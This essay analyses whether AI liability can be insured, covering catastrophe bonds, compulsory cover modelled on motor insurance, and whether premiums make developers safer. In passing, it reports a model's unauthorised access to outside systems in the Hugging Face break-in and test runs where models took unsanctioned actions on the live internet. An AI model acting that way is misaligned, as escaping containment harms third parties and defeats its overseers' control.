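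AIUC tests the whole system with thousands of simulated attacks before it offers cover, and the established insurer Beazley backs the policies, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. This testing may find weaknesses that the customer can fix. But a certificate describes the version that AIUC tested, and developers can later update the underlying model.

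Firms that rent frontier models most need cover and are also the hardest to insure. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes firms that build on ChatGPT. An underwriter deciding what to cover and at what price can inspect a company's own model and training data, but neither the underwriter nor the firm renting a frontier model can inspect that model.

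Low limits also protect insurers. If an insurer had 1,000 customers with $25 million limits, and one failure cost 20% of them the full amount, it would owe $5 billion. The easiest way to avoid such a loss is to sell fewer policies, so the number of these products can grow quickly while they cover little of the total risk.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025.

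| Criterion | What insurers look for | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and are reasonably predictable | Nobody can validate the systems well enough to tell |
| **Maximum possible loss (fails)** | The insurer could survive it | One failure can spread across many customers |
| **Average loss (fails)** | Moderate | Some incidents cost a great deal |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | There is little data yet |
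| **Information asymmetry (fails)** | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how customers use AI |
| Adequate premiums | They cover the losses and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | High enough to be useful to the customer | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Insurance agrees with society's values | Some uses are harmful or biased |
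| Legal permissibility | The law is clear enough to write a policy | Copyright and liability law are changing |

CSIS lists loss frequency as one of the failures in one place and average loss in another. The association's summary lists average loss, and its full report predicts that losses will become frequent enough within a few years. The report also describes the scoring as subjective. It used a survey from early 2025 to study businesses that use generative AI, so it did not test whether insurers could cover a catastrophe caused by a frontier developer.

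Losses involving AI can vary so widely that their average is of little use to an insurer. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while a deepfake of company executives cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Insurers can make the risk manageable by setting a limit on each policy, which caps both its average and maximum loss. Customers then bear any losses above the limit.

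Insurers also lack information about their customers. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI. The Geneva Association's survey found that firms that had already suffered severe AI failures were the most interested in cover. Insurers call this adverse selection, where the customers most likely to claim are the keenest to buy.

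CSIS, whose sponsor promotes independent verifiers, considers this the most fundamental failure and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to repair. Better information would help insurers tell a careful deployer from a careless one. But 2,000 careful deployers with excellent audits could still lose money on the same day if they all used the same faulty model.

### Borrowing from investors before the disaster

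Insurers have another way to raise money for rare, very large losses such as hurricanes. They sell catastrophe bonds, which work roughly like this:

1. An insurer or other company that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the entity holds their money in safe assets.
3. The sponsor pays the investors a yearly coupon, which does the job of an insurance premium.
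4. If an event that the contract defines as a trigger occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to the sponsor, and the investors lose it.
5. If the bond reaches the end of its term without a trigger, the investors get their money back.

The bond money is in place from the first day, so the protection does not depend on an insurer surviving the disaster. Investors can also spread their money across many bonds, much as Jaffee suggested they could across many insurers.

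In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026), Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, sponsored by frontier developers. The coupon on each developer's bonds would rise or fall with an independent score of its safety practices, called a Catastrophic Risk Index.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an additional four to six times that amount for taking a poorly understood risk, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. On a $500 million bond, a developer would pay $50 million to $70 million a year, or five to seven times the expected payout of $10 million. The multiple in the shared-model example is about two and a half. Regulators might have to make the bonds compulsory, as Reti and Weil suggest.

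A catastrophe bond's contract has to say exactly what counts as a catastrophe and so triggers payment. Paying only after a court judgment would be accurate but slow, and the bond would have paid nothing after the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face did not sue. Paying after a measurable event would be much faster. But if that event were a model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, the bond could have paid out in July for an incident that did little lasting damage. It might have paid again soon afterwards, because CSIS reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

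A third design would pay once AI-related losses across the industry passed a set total. This suits attacks of unknown origin because nobody would need to find out whose model was responsible, although someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. But a careful developer's bond could pay for a careless competitor's accident, giving developers less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by moving money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

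A developer knows much more about its models than the investors who would bear the risk. If a company became unusually keen to sell bonds just before releasing a new model, investors would have reason to suspect that it knew of a danger they didn't. The index is supposed to solve this through disclosure and outside audits, but it would need evaluators with access to the models. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated benchmarks prevented the insurance market from evaluating frontier models at all.

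Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. The signal would be weak, though, because investors who refuse might think a catastrophe is likely or might be unable to tell how likely it is.

**Market size.** AI Frontiers estimates that the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million if five developers each paid about $10 million a year. All five would share that amount, which is not much more than OpenAI's one reported policy. The proposal treats this as a starting point and suggests that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even then, it would cover only 15% to 25% of the illustrative $20 billion failure.

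Capital markets as a whole could absorb $20 billion, so the obstacle is again the price. Investors would want a higher return for taking on a risk that would probably also bring down their AI shares on the same day. They could hedge by betting against technology shares, as the proposal suggests, but the coupon would have to cover the cost.

### The case against pessimism

The American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI cover will grow from its small beginnings as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Abraham and Sharkey also recommend considering each category of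 AI liability, such as bodily injury or property damage, separately, because they think trouble in one need not spread to the others.

Specialist AI policies exist and their coverage limits are rising from zero. Some insurers may prefer to cover AI risk for a premium when competitors exclude it. A lawyer who defends insured companies told Jergler that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI. This market could work well for a clinic whose AI tool misreads one scan, or a shop whose chatbot mistakenly promises a refund, because such losses are modest, fairly frequent and mostly independent.

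CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Because the new exclusions remove silent cover, a business could lose its old cover several years before it can buy a good replacement. The CrowdStrike outage suggested that even a mature market may cover only a small part of the losses from a shared failure.

Nor would more liability cover help the victim of an attack that nobody can trace, who could claim only on its own insurance.

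Dividing AI liability into categories helps courts more than it helps reinsurers. Suppose a faulty model update causes wrong diagnoses in hospitals, unlawful rejections of job applicants and misdirected payments in the same week. The resulting claims for malpractice, discrimination and negligence would fall under different policies from different insurers, but a reinsurer that had covered all those insurers would have to pay on all of them at once.

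## Compulsory liability insurance, from motor cover to frontier AI

Frontier AI developers can buy only a few hundred million dollars of liability cover, and insurers are excluding AI from the ordinary policies that deployers rely on. A government could make cover compulsory, as nearly every government has done for cars. That would create demand but might not bring in insurers willing to sell the cover, a problem that matters far more for a handful of AI companies than for millions of motorists.

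### What the law asks of motorists and their insurers

In Britain, anyone who uses a car on a public road, or lets someone else use it, needs a policy that covers injury and damage to other people. EU countries and nearly all American states impose a similar duty, but they set very different minimum amounts of cover.

| | United Kingdom | EU minimum | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Unlimited | €6.45 million per accident, or €1.3 million per victim | $25,000 per person, $50,000 per accident |
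| Property damage | £1.2 million per accident | €1.3 million per accident | $25,000 per accident |
| Victim's claim on the insurer | Direct | Direct | Generally only after winning against the driver |

Suppose a driver injures a cyclist and the damages come to 400,000 in the local currency. A British or EU policy would cover all of it. An Ohio driver's minimum policy would cover $25,000, about 6%, and the cyclist would have to pursue the driver for the rest. A driver with no savings can therefore obey the law and still be judgment-proof.

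Britain checks compliance largely by computer. Insurers enter their policies in a shared database, police cameras compare it with passing number plates, and officers can seize a car that has no entry. The licensing agency also writes to the keepers of uninsured cars, even if nobody has seen the car on the road. An injured pedestrian who notes the number plate can find the insurer through the same database. (These checks miss some drivers, and the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers need another source of money.)

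British and EU law lets the victim claim directly from the insurer, so it doesn't matter much if the driver has gone bankrupt. The insurer also can't use most of the defences against the victim that it could use against its own customer. Even if a British policy covers only drivers over 25 and roadworthy cars, the insurer still has to pay a pedestrian hit by a 19-year-old driving on bald tyres. If the customer lied on the application form, the insurer can't avoid paying the victim by cancelling the policy after the crash, though it can try to recover the money from the customer. The few exceptions include passengers who knew that the car was stolen.

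Without rules like these, a compulsory AI insurance policy could satisfy the law and still leave the victim unpaid, for example because the deployer had skipped a security update.

### When the car drives itself

Britain has already adapted its motor insurance rules to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim even if no driver was at fault and nobody has shown that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

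The car's insurer would thus pay a cyclist with £3 million of injuries, and any later dispute about the software would be between two companies with lawyers and engineers. If the owner had failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer could refuse to pay for the owner's injuries. It would still have to pay the cyclist, but could recover the money from the owner.

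The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a company to be responsible for how each type of car drives itself. The government will authorise the car only if that company is of good repute and in good financial standing, so the insurer can sue a company that should be able to pay. Ministers scheduled the full system for the second half of 2027, so insurers have almost no experience of claims.

The insurer recovers only if the manufacturer is liable. British product liability law gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when they supplied the product. The insurer then bears the loss and passes it on to motorists through premiums. A faulty update could also make thousands of cars crash at once. Many insurers would then try to recover their losses from one manufacturer, which might not have the money.

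For AI, the most useful feature of the 2018 Act may be that the insurer takes over the victim's rights against the manufacturer. Ordinarily, an insurer that pays for its customer's liability takes over the customer's rights. In the earlier example, a software firm's invoicing agent did $10 million of damage to strangers, and the firm's contract with OpenAI capped its recovery at $300,000. That cap would limit an insurer that took over the firm's rights but not one that took over the strangers' rights, because the strangers never signed the contract. The law would also have to stop the developer from recovering the money from the firm under its indemnity.

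### The economic case for compulsion

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, gave the standard analysis of why judgment-proof companies take too little care and buy too little insurance. The start-up from the first section has $2 million in assets and a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. Full cover would cost about $500,000 a year and protect the company from an expected loss of only $20,000. Almost all of the premium would cover harm to other people that the company could otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt, so it won't buy the policy unless someone requires it to.

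Compulsory cover fixes this if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. The start-up then buys the $100,000 safeguard, because removing the danger saves it a $500,000 premium.

If the insurer can't see the safeguard, it has to charge $500,000 whether or not the start-up installs it. The start-up can then have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when it would have paid up to $20,000 a year to protect its own $2 million. With full cover that money is no longer at risk, so the start-up would not spend even $15,000 on a device that removed the danger. A $1 million deductible would restore only half of the original incentive. Shavell's case for a mandate in his 2005 paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, also depends on insurers being able to observe safeguards.

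With a flat premium, the mandate still limits how much risky business people do, even where it cannot make them do it more carefully. The start-up has to pay $500,000 a year to sell its product, so it will withdraw the product if it isn't worth that much.

Evidence from the United States suggests that compulsory motor insurance can increase road deaths. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made motor insurance compulsory. Careful people may be more likely to insure, which would bias a simple comparison of insured and uninsured drivers, so Cohen and Dehejia used the new laws to isolate the effect of cover that drivers were forced to buy. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers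 raised road deaths by about 2%, and that no-fault laws, under which drivers claim on their own insurance and have less right to sue, raised them by about 6%.

Taken literally, the first estimate means that cutting the share of uninsured drivers from 20% to 10% would raise road deaths by about a fifth. That seems a large effect, since insured drivers still risk their own lives. The method assumes that an insurance law affects deaths only by getting more drivers insured, but a state that passes one may also be changing its policing or drink-driving laws in the same years. The share of uninsured drivers is itself an estimate, which the industry derives from claims. In 2001, David Loughran of the research institute RAND found no effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents, and researchers still disagree about whether there is one.

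Shavell's argument predicts a result in this direction for insurers that knew little about how their customers drove. The study counted deaths but not the compensation victims gained, so it doesn't show that compulsory cover was a mistake. But the result does make it hard to assume that a mandate for AI developers would make them more careful just because an insurer's money was at stake.

### From millions of drivers to a handful of developers

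Motor insurance works smoothly because conditions are very favourable. An illustrative insurer with a million drivers, each with a 5% chance a year of a $10,000 claim, expects to pay $500 million a year. If accidents are independent, the worst year in 200 costs only about $506 million. At the 8% return on capital assumed earlier, holding enough capital to cover that year adds less than 50 cents per driver to a premium of $500.

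Now suppose an insurer covers five AI developers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion loss, and that these losses are also independent, which is a generous assumption. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, but in the worst year in 200 it would pay the full $2 billion. It therefore needs another $1.9 billion of capital, which costs $152 million a year. Each developer pays about $50 million a year to cover an expected loss of $20 million, even before accounting for any shared flaw.

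The motor insurer also finds out much sooner than the AI insurer if its price is wrong. With about 50,000 claims a year, it will know within months. The AI insurer expects a claim about one year in 20, and by then its customers will be selling very different products from the ones it first priced.

Motor losses are usually modest, but a few are very large. In 2001 a Land Rover left a motorway near Selby in England, came to rest on a railway line and caused a train crash that killed ten people. The claims ran to tens of millions of pounds. Insurers can absorb a disaster like that because millions of other drivers pay premiums and very few of them cause losses that large. An insurer with only five customers would not have enough other premiums to cover such a loss.

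Compulsory insurance like motor cover suits AI deployers better than developers, because deployers are numerous and their losses are mostly small. This may not hold if a model that many deployers use fails.

### What the proposed AI mandates would require

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most detailed design, comparing a mandate Trout considers poor with one he favours. His employer, AIUC, could gain from a mandate but did not fund the article.

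In the poor version, many developers and deployers would have to insure against many kinds of harm, up to perhaps $100 million, and insurers could write exclusions. Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete, charging too little in order to win customers and collect data, and studying the risk closely only after losses occurred. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest companies would comply through captive insurers, which have little reason to question their owners' decisions.

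Trout prefers a narrow mandate with limits of about $2 billion or more. Only the few frontier developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophic harms. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear weapons, or systemic failures among AI agents. Insurers would need high financial strength ratings, and developers could not use their own captive insurers.

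He concentrates on catastrophes for two main reasons. Customers and the market already punish a developer for ordinary product faults, but they put little pressure on it to prevent a rare disaster that would harm strangers. And an insurer that might lose $2 billion would have to study how such a disaster could happen before selling the policy.

Trout judges insurance by whether it reduces harm. On the question of who pays victims, the broad mandate deserves more credit. Small deployers are the companies most likely to be judgment-proof, and even a $100 million policy would fully compensate the strangers whom the invoicing agent harmed. The narrow mandate would do nothing for them. Anthropic could agree to a $1.5 billion settlement without a policy anywhere near that size, so $2 billion of cover may add little to what a rich developer could pay in a good year. It would add much more after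 a disaster that had frightened off the developer's investors.

Weil's discussion of compulsory insurance in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) starts from a dispute over auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management. Weil objects that a verifier that depends on developers for repeat business will be tempted to go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did with mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. Government licensing could restrain this only if officials knew enough to second-guess the verifiers, but officials' lack of expertise was the reason for using private verifiers.

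An insurer can hire the same experts and has to pay if they are wrong. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now familiar on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. But a rogue AI model may break into a company that never bought anything from the model's developer, so customers won't demand enough safety on that company's behalf.

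The argument is strong for losses that happen fairly often. For rare ones, an insurer can underprice the risk for a long time before it has to pay a claim. If it charges half the proper price to cover a disaster with a 1% annual chance, it has a 90% chance of avoiding that disaster for ten years, while undercutting competitors that price the risk correctly. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because those losses would bankrupt the insurer. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight.

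Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has also called on governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. He too thinks insurers with money at stake would want an honest assessment of the risk.

### What Anthropic has asked Congress for

The legislation that Anthropic is promoting includes none of this. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed testing for catastrophic risks, independent evaluation, incident reports and penalties, but no duty to insure. It also said that complying with such a law should not protect a developer from liability.

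Anthropic then drafted a bill from the framework and circulated it to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. That damage threshold is more than three times the $300 million of AI cover that OpenAI reportedly has. The published accounts of the bill mention no duty to insure. The bill would thus try to prevent disasters of that size, but victims would have to seek compensation elsewhere if it failed.

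The draft also has the weakness Weil complains of. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or set standards, whereas the June framework had suggested rating them and assigning them to developers at random. The bill would also override state laws that govern frontier AI. Depending on the final wording, these could include a law requiring frontier developers to buy insurance.

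Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said that the company will revise its draft bill's wording on state laws and that the draft leaves out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A month later, the company's chief executive proposed more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for legislation, none of them a duty to insure: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier.

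### If the insurer refuses

A driver turned down by one insurer can try another, and most American states have a scheme that places high-risk drivers with an insurer. Trout expects his mandate to produce a single insurer. Any developer it refused would have to stop work at the frontier, so the insurer would in effect license developers.

Weil replies that if a company has to change course because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is fair when the premium reflects real danger, but less convincing when the insurer doesn't understand the model. This seems likely at first, given Gallagher Re's conclusion that the insurance market could not evaluate frontier models. Weil would let insurers charge more for whatever they can't assess, and he expects developers to share more information to bring the price down. But if insurers refuse cover instead of charging more, the developer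 can't stay in business.

Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. A newcomer would then need its competitors to insure it before it could compete, and someone outside the mutual would have to hear appeals against refusals. Weil sees an advantage in officials having to check only an insurer's solvency and conduct, but with only that information they could hardly decide whether a refusal was justified.

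A lenient insurer would also be a problem, because the government might leave safety to it and never build its own expertise. Trout takes this seriously, but answers that private rules often work best under the threat of public ones, and that insurers have sometimes lobbied for stricter laws, as they did on airbags.

### If nobody will sell the cover

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few would sell each developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. Developers could afford more cover but would struggle to find anyone to provide it. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, around 1% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

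He therefore proposes that policymakers encourage the developers to form a mutual, which should be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members. If the developers failed to agree, the government would create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which insurers share a risk that the ordinary market won't take, and require insurers to join. Forcing them to join would at least ensure that someone sold the cover, but it would make them put capital behind a risk they have already judged not worth taking, and they would want to recover the cost from their other customers.

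Weil is less worried that insurers won't offer cover, because they covered nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses. Trout, however, writes that insurers offered no nuclear cover at first, until the government intervened. He finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even when the odds are uncertain, and that the ruinous losses come from dangers nobody had thought of. He would have the mandate require insurers to search for new threats.

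Both accept that private cover is limited. Weil would limit the duty to insure to what private capital can pay, and wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses so that developers bear some of the cost of disasters that almost happened. He hopes that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment during tests, would also prevent many larger ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because the same containment failures could have let a more dangerous model out. But victims of a disaster that happened anyway would still need compensation, and $2 billion would cover only a tenth of the illustrative $20 billion failure.

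### If nobody is liable

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so requiring AI developers to buy it doesn't cover harms for which they aren't liable. Their premiums won't reflect the danger of those harms either. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, addressed to a California working group that had suggested insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on society. Gaps in the law, legal immunities and weak enforcement would all limit compulsory insurance in this way.

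Under a fault standard, a developer is liable only if it falls below normal industry practice. Trout argues that a dominant insurer could then keep claims low by making sure its customers meet that practice, and would have little reason to pay for research that would raise the standard for everyone. He would pair compulsory insurance with strict liability, so that each serious accident costs the insurer money whether or not the developer was careless.

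Britain's rule for self-driving cars avoids part of this problem. Parliament made the insurer liable to the victim and left open what the manufacturer might owe. Congress could likewise make a developer's insurer pay, up to a fixed amount, whenever the developer's model caused a listed kind of harm. Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm, and AI agents have no equivalent of a number plate to identify them.

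## Whether premiums make insured companies safer

Weil and Trout both expect compulsory insurance to do more than provide compensation. They think an insurer with its own money at stake would make a developer more careful. Insurance can also have the opposite effect, known as moral hazard, because a company that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to prevent them. Whether insured companies end up safer depends on which effect is stronger, and the evidence from car and cyber insurance is mixed.

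### What an insurer can do about moral hazard

Suppose a company owns a warehouse with a 2% chance each year of a $1 million fire, and sprinklers costing $6,000 a year would halve that chance. (These figures, like those for the developer below, are illustrative.) Without insurance, the company installs the sprinklers because they save it $10,000 a year in expected losses. If it has full cover at a flat premium, the sprinklers save it nothing, so it doesn't install them.

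The insurer can try to restore the incentive with a deductible. If the company bears the first $100,000 of any fire, sprinklers save it $1,000 a year, which is too little to justify installing them. The deductible would have to reach $600,000 before the company bought them, and the policy would then cover less than half the loss. A risk-based premium, which rises and falls with the policyholder's own risk, works better. If the insurer lowers the premium by $10,000 for companies with sprinklers, the company will buy them and stay fully covered.

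But the insurer has to know that the sprinklers exist and work, so it may need to send an inspector. It can also refuse to insure a warehouse without sprinklers. This works even if the insurer can't calculate the right discount, but only if the company can't easily buy cover elsewhere or go without it.

### What a safer developer would save

Suppose a frontier AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $30 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected loss from $300 million a year to $150 million, so it is worth $150 million a year to society, three times what it costs.

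If the developer's policy has a $1 billion limit, however, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so the safeguard lowers even a perfectly priced premium by just $5 million.

| Policy limit | Premium without safeguard | Premium with safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10m | $5m | $5m |
| $2bn | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| $10bn | $100m | $50m | $50m |
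| $30bn | $300m | $150m | $150m |

Lower premiums would cover the cost of the safeguard only if the policy limit were about $10 billion, more than 30 times the AI cover that OpenAI reportedly has. Under Trout's proposed $2 billion mandate, the developer would recover a fifth of the cost.

The incentive to adopt a safeguard also depends on how much of its own money the developer could lose. If the disaster would also wipe out $9 billion of its assets, a $1 billion policy raises the total at stake to $10 billion, and the safeguard saves just enough to cover its cost. A developer with $3 billion to lose and the same policy would save only $20 million a year, less than the safeguard costs. So a premium discount matters most when the developer has few assets relative to the harm it could do, which is also when it would need the largest policy.

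Actual premiums are much higher than expected claims. Insurers have quoted Trout 6% to 10% of the limit, so $1 billion of cover would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. If the safeguard halved that price, the saving would nearly pay for it. I would not count on a discount that large, because most of the premium pays for uncertainty and capital, and the insurer would still have to keep almost $1 billion available.

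Refusing cover unless the developer adopts the safeguard could work where the discount fails. The requirement costs the insurer nothing and saves it $5 million a year in expected claims. If the law required cover and only one insurer sold it, the developer would have to spend the $50 million or stop work. With several insurers, a competitor could drop the requirement, charge $5 million more and win the customer. However, a single insurer would gain just as much by requiring a $50 million measure whose only benefit was saving $5 million in claims.

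### Evidence from drivers

Motor insurers have adjusted prices to behaviour for decades, mostly through experience rating, which raises a driver's premium after a claim. If each claim adds 25%, a driver who pays €400 a year would pay €100 more after the next claim, and a driver whose record has already raised the premium to €800 would pay €200 more. Because a claim makes the next one more expensive, drivers who respond to price should become more careful after a claim. This effect is hard to see in simple statistics because bad drivers tend to keep having claims.

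*Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) shows how to separate the two effects by following drivers' claims over time. It found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance, which means it found no sign that drivers took more care when their next claim would cost them more. Perhaps people already drive about as carefully as they can because they don't want to die.

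Price did seem to affect how people drove in Quebec. Pinquet, Dionne and Vanasse studied the province's public insurance plan and found that a rating scheme introduced in 1992 reduced traffic violations by 15%. They also found that drivers became more careful as penalty points brought them closer to losing their licences, a threat similar to being refused cover. The 15% figure is for violations, not crashes, so the effect on injuries may have been smaller.

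The most encouraging figure comes from telematics, which uses devices or phone apps to let an insurer monitor how someone drives. Trout cites an American study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer still. The drivers who refused might not have improved as much if they had been monitored.

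These findings are compatible with Cohen and Dehejia's estimate that compulsory cover increased road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia studied what happened when uninsured drivers got cover, while the other studies looked at how prices and monitoring affected drivers who already had it. I think insurers get the best results when they can watch behaviour directly rather than rely on past claims, which are a much cruder guide.

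Liability insurance for companies has more moral hazard to overcome than car insurance, because a driver who causes a crash may be hurt in it, while a developer's staff may be nowhere near the harm their model does. Pollution insurance is a closer comparison for AI. According to the studies Trout reviews, insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, but insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have made them safer. That supports his emphasis on catastrophes, although an inspector can check a storage tank for leaks far more easily than a language model for dangerous tendencies.

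### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would reward good computer security with lower premiums, as fire insurers reward sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to make policyholders more secure.

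Part of the trouble was that insurers lacked information about attacks. The law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims predicted future ones poorly. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

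Insurers also struggled to tell how well each customer protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same premium as before.

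Better inspections were available, but brokers and customers disliked them, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to one that didn't. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that lawyers made it harder for insurers to learn from claims. The lawyers insurers supplied to manage an incident sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained it. Avoiding a record lowered the policyholder's risk of losing a lawsuit but didn't help other companies with the same weakness.

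In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. They scan customers' systems continuously and have largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack. The business is also profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, which moved people to remote work and made attacks easier.

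The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if ransomware claims were already surging in 2019. More importantly, insurers' profits don't show that their customers suffer fewer break-ins, because insurers can profit just by charging enough in total. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that pricing by revenue and industry may be enough to keep insurers solvent. The newer practice of requiring specific controls is better evidence for Trout's side, and it suggests that requirements have done more than discounts to make customers safer.

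### The argument over regulation by insurance

The best-known case for insurers as regulators is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. They argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies or courts do, and lose money when they misjudge it. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they write that competition should help, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut its premiums and win customers from its competitors.

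They also think prices have an advantage over rules. A regulator has to decide whether everyone must adopt a safety measure, while an insurer can offer a discount equal to the harm prevented and let each customer decide whether the measure is worth its cost. This breaks down for the developer in the earlier example, whose discount could equal only the harm that its insurer would have paid for.

Insurers sometimes have reason to encourage precautions that individuals would not take on their own. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so the buyer gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of that benefit, and insurers often gave owners a 20% discount for installing it. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would gain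 if one developer's safety research helped the others.

The main critics Trout answers are Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Sceptics argue that much of what insurers do only reverses the increase in risk that insurance caused. If a warehouse owner removes its sprinklers after buying a policy, an insurer that persuades it to put them back has only returned the company to where it was before. Abraham and Schwarcz even regard a deductible as an uninsured part of the loss rather than a tool for reducing moral hazard. Trout answers that small payments by the customer can change behaviour by more than their size would suggest.

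I find their second objection harder to answer. If one insurer spends money making its customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower premium without having spent anything. Insurers who expect this will spend less on prevention. But these critics accept that specialist insurers can be quite effective.

Trout would settle the dispute by asking two questions about any industry. The first is how careless its companies would be without insurance. The warehouse owner was already taking the right amount of care, so insurance could only leave that unchanged or make it worse. A company that is judgment-proof, or whose founders underestimate rare disasters, takes too little care without insurance, and an insurer can improve on that.

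The other question is whether insurers will make the effort. Trout finds that they try harder with a few large policies than with many small ones, and that policies above roughly $100 million get particular attention. Specialist insurers and mutuals do better than general ones. Clear, strict liability helps because it leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvring. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims, for example, have mostly coached them on how to avoid being sued.

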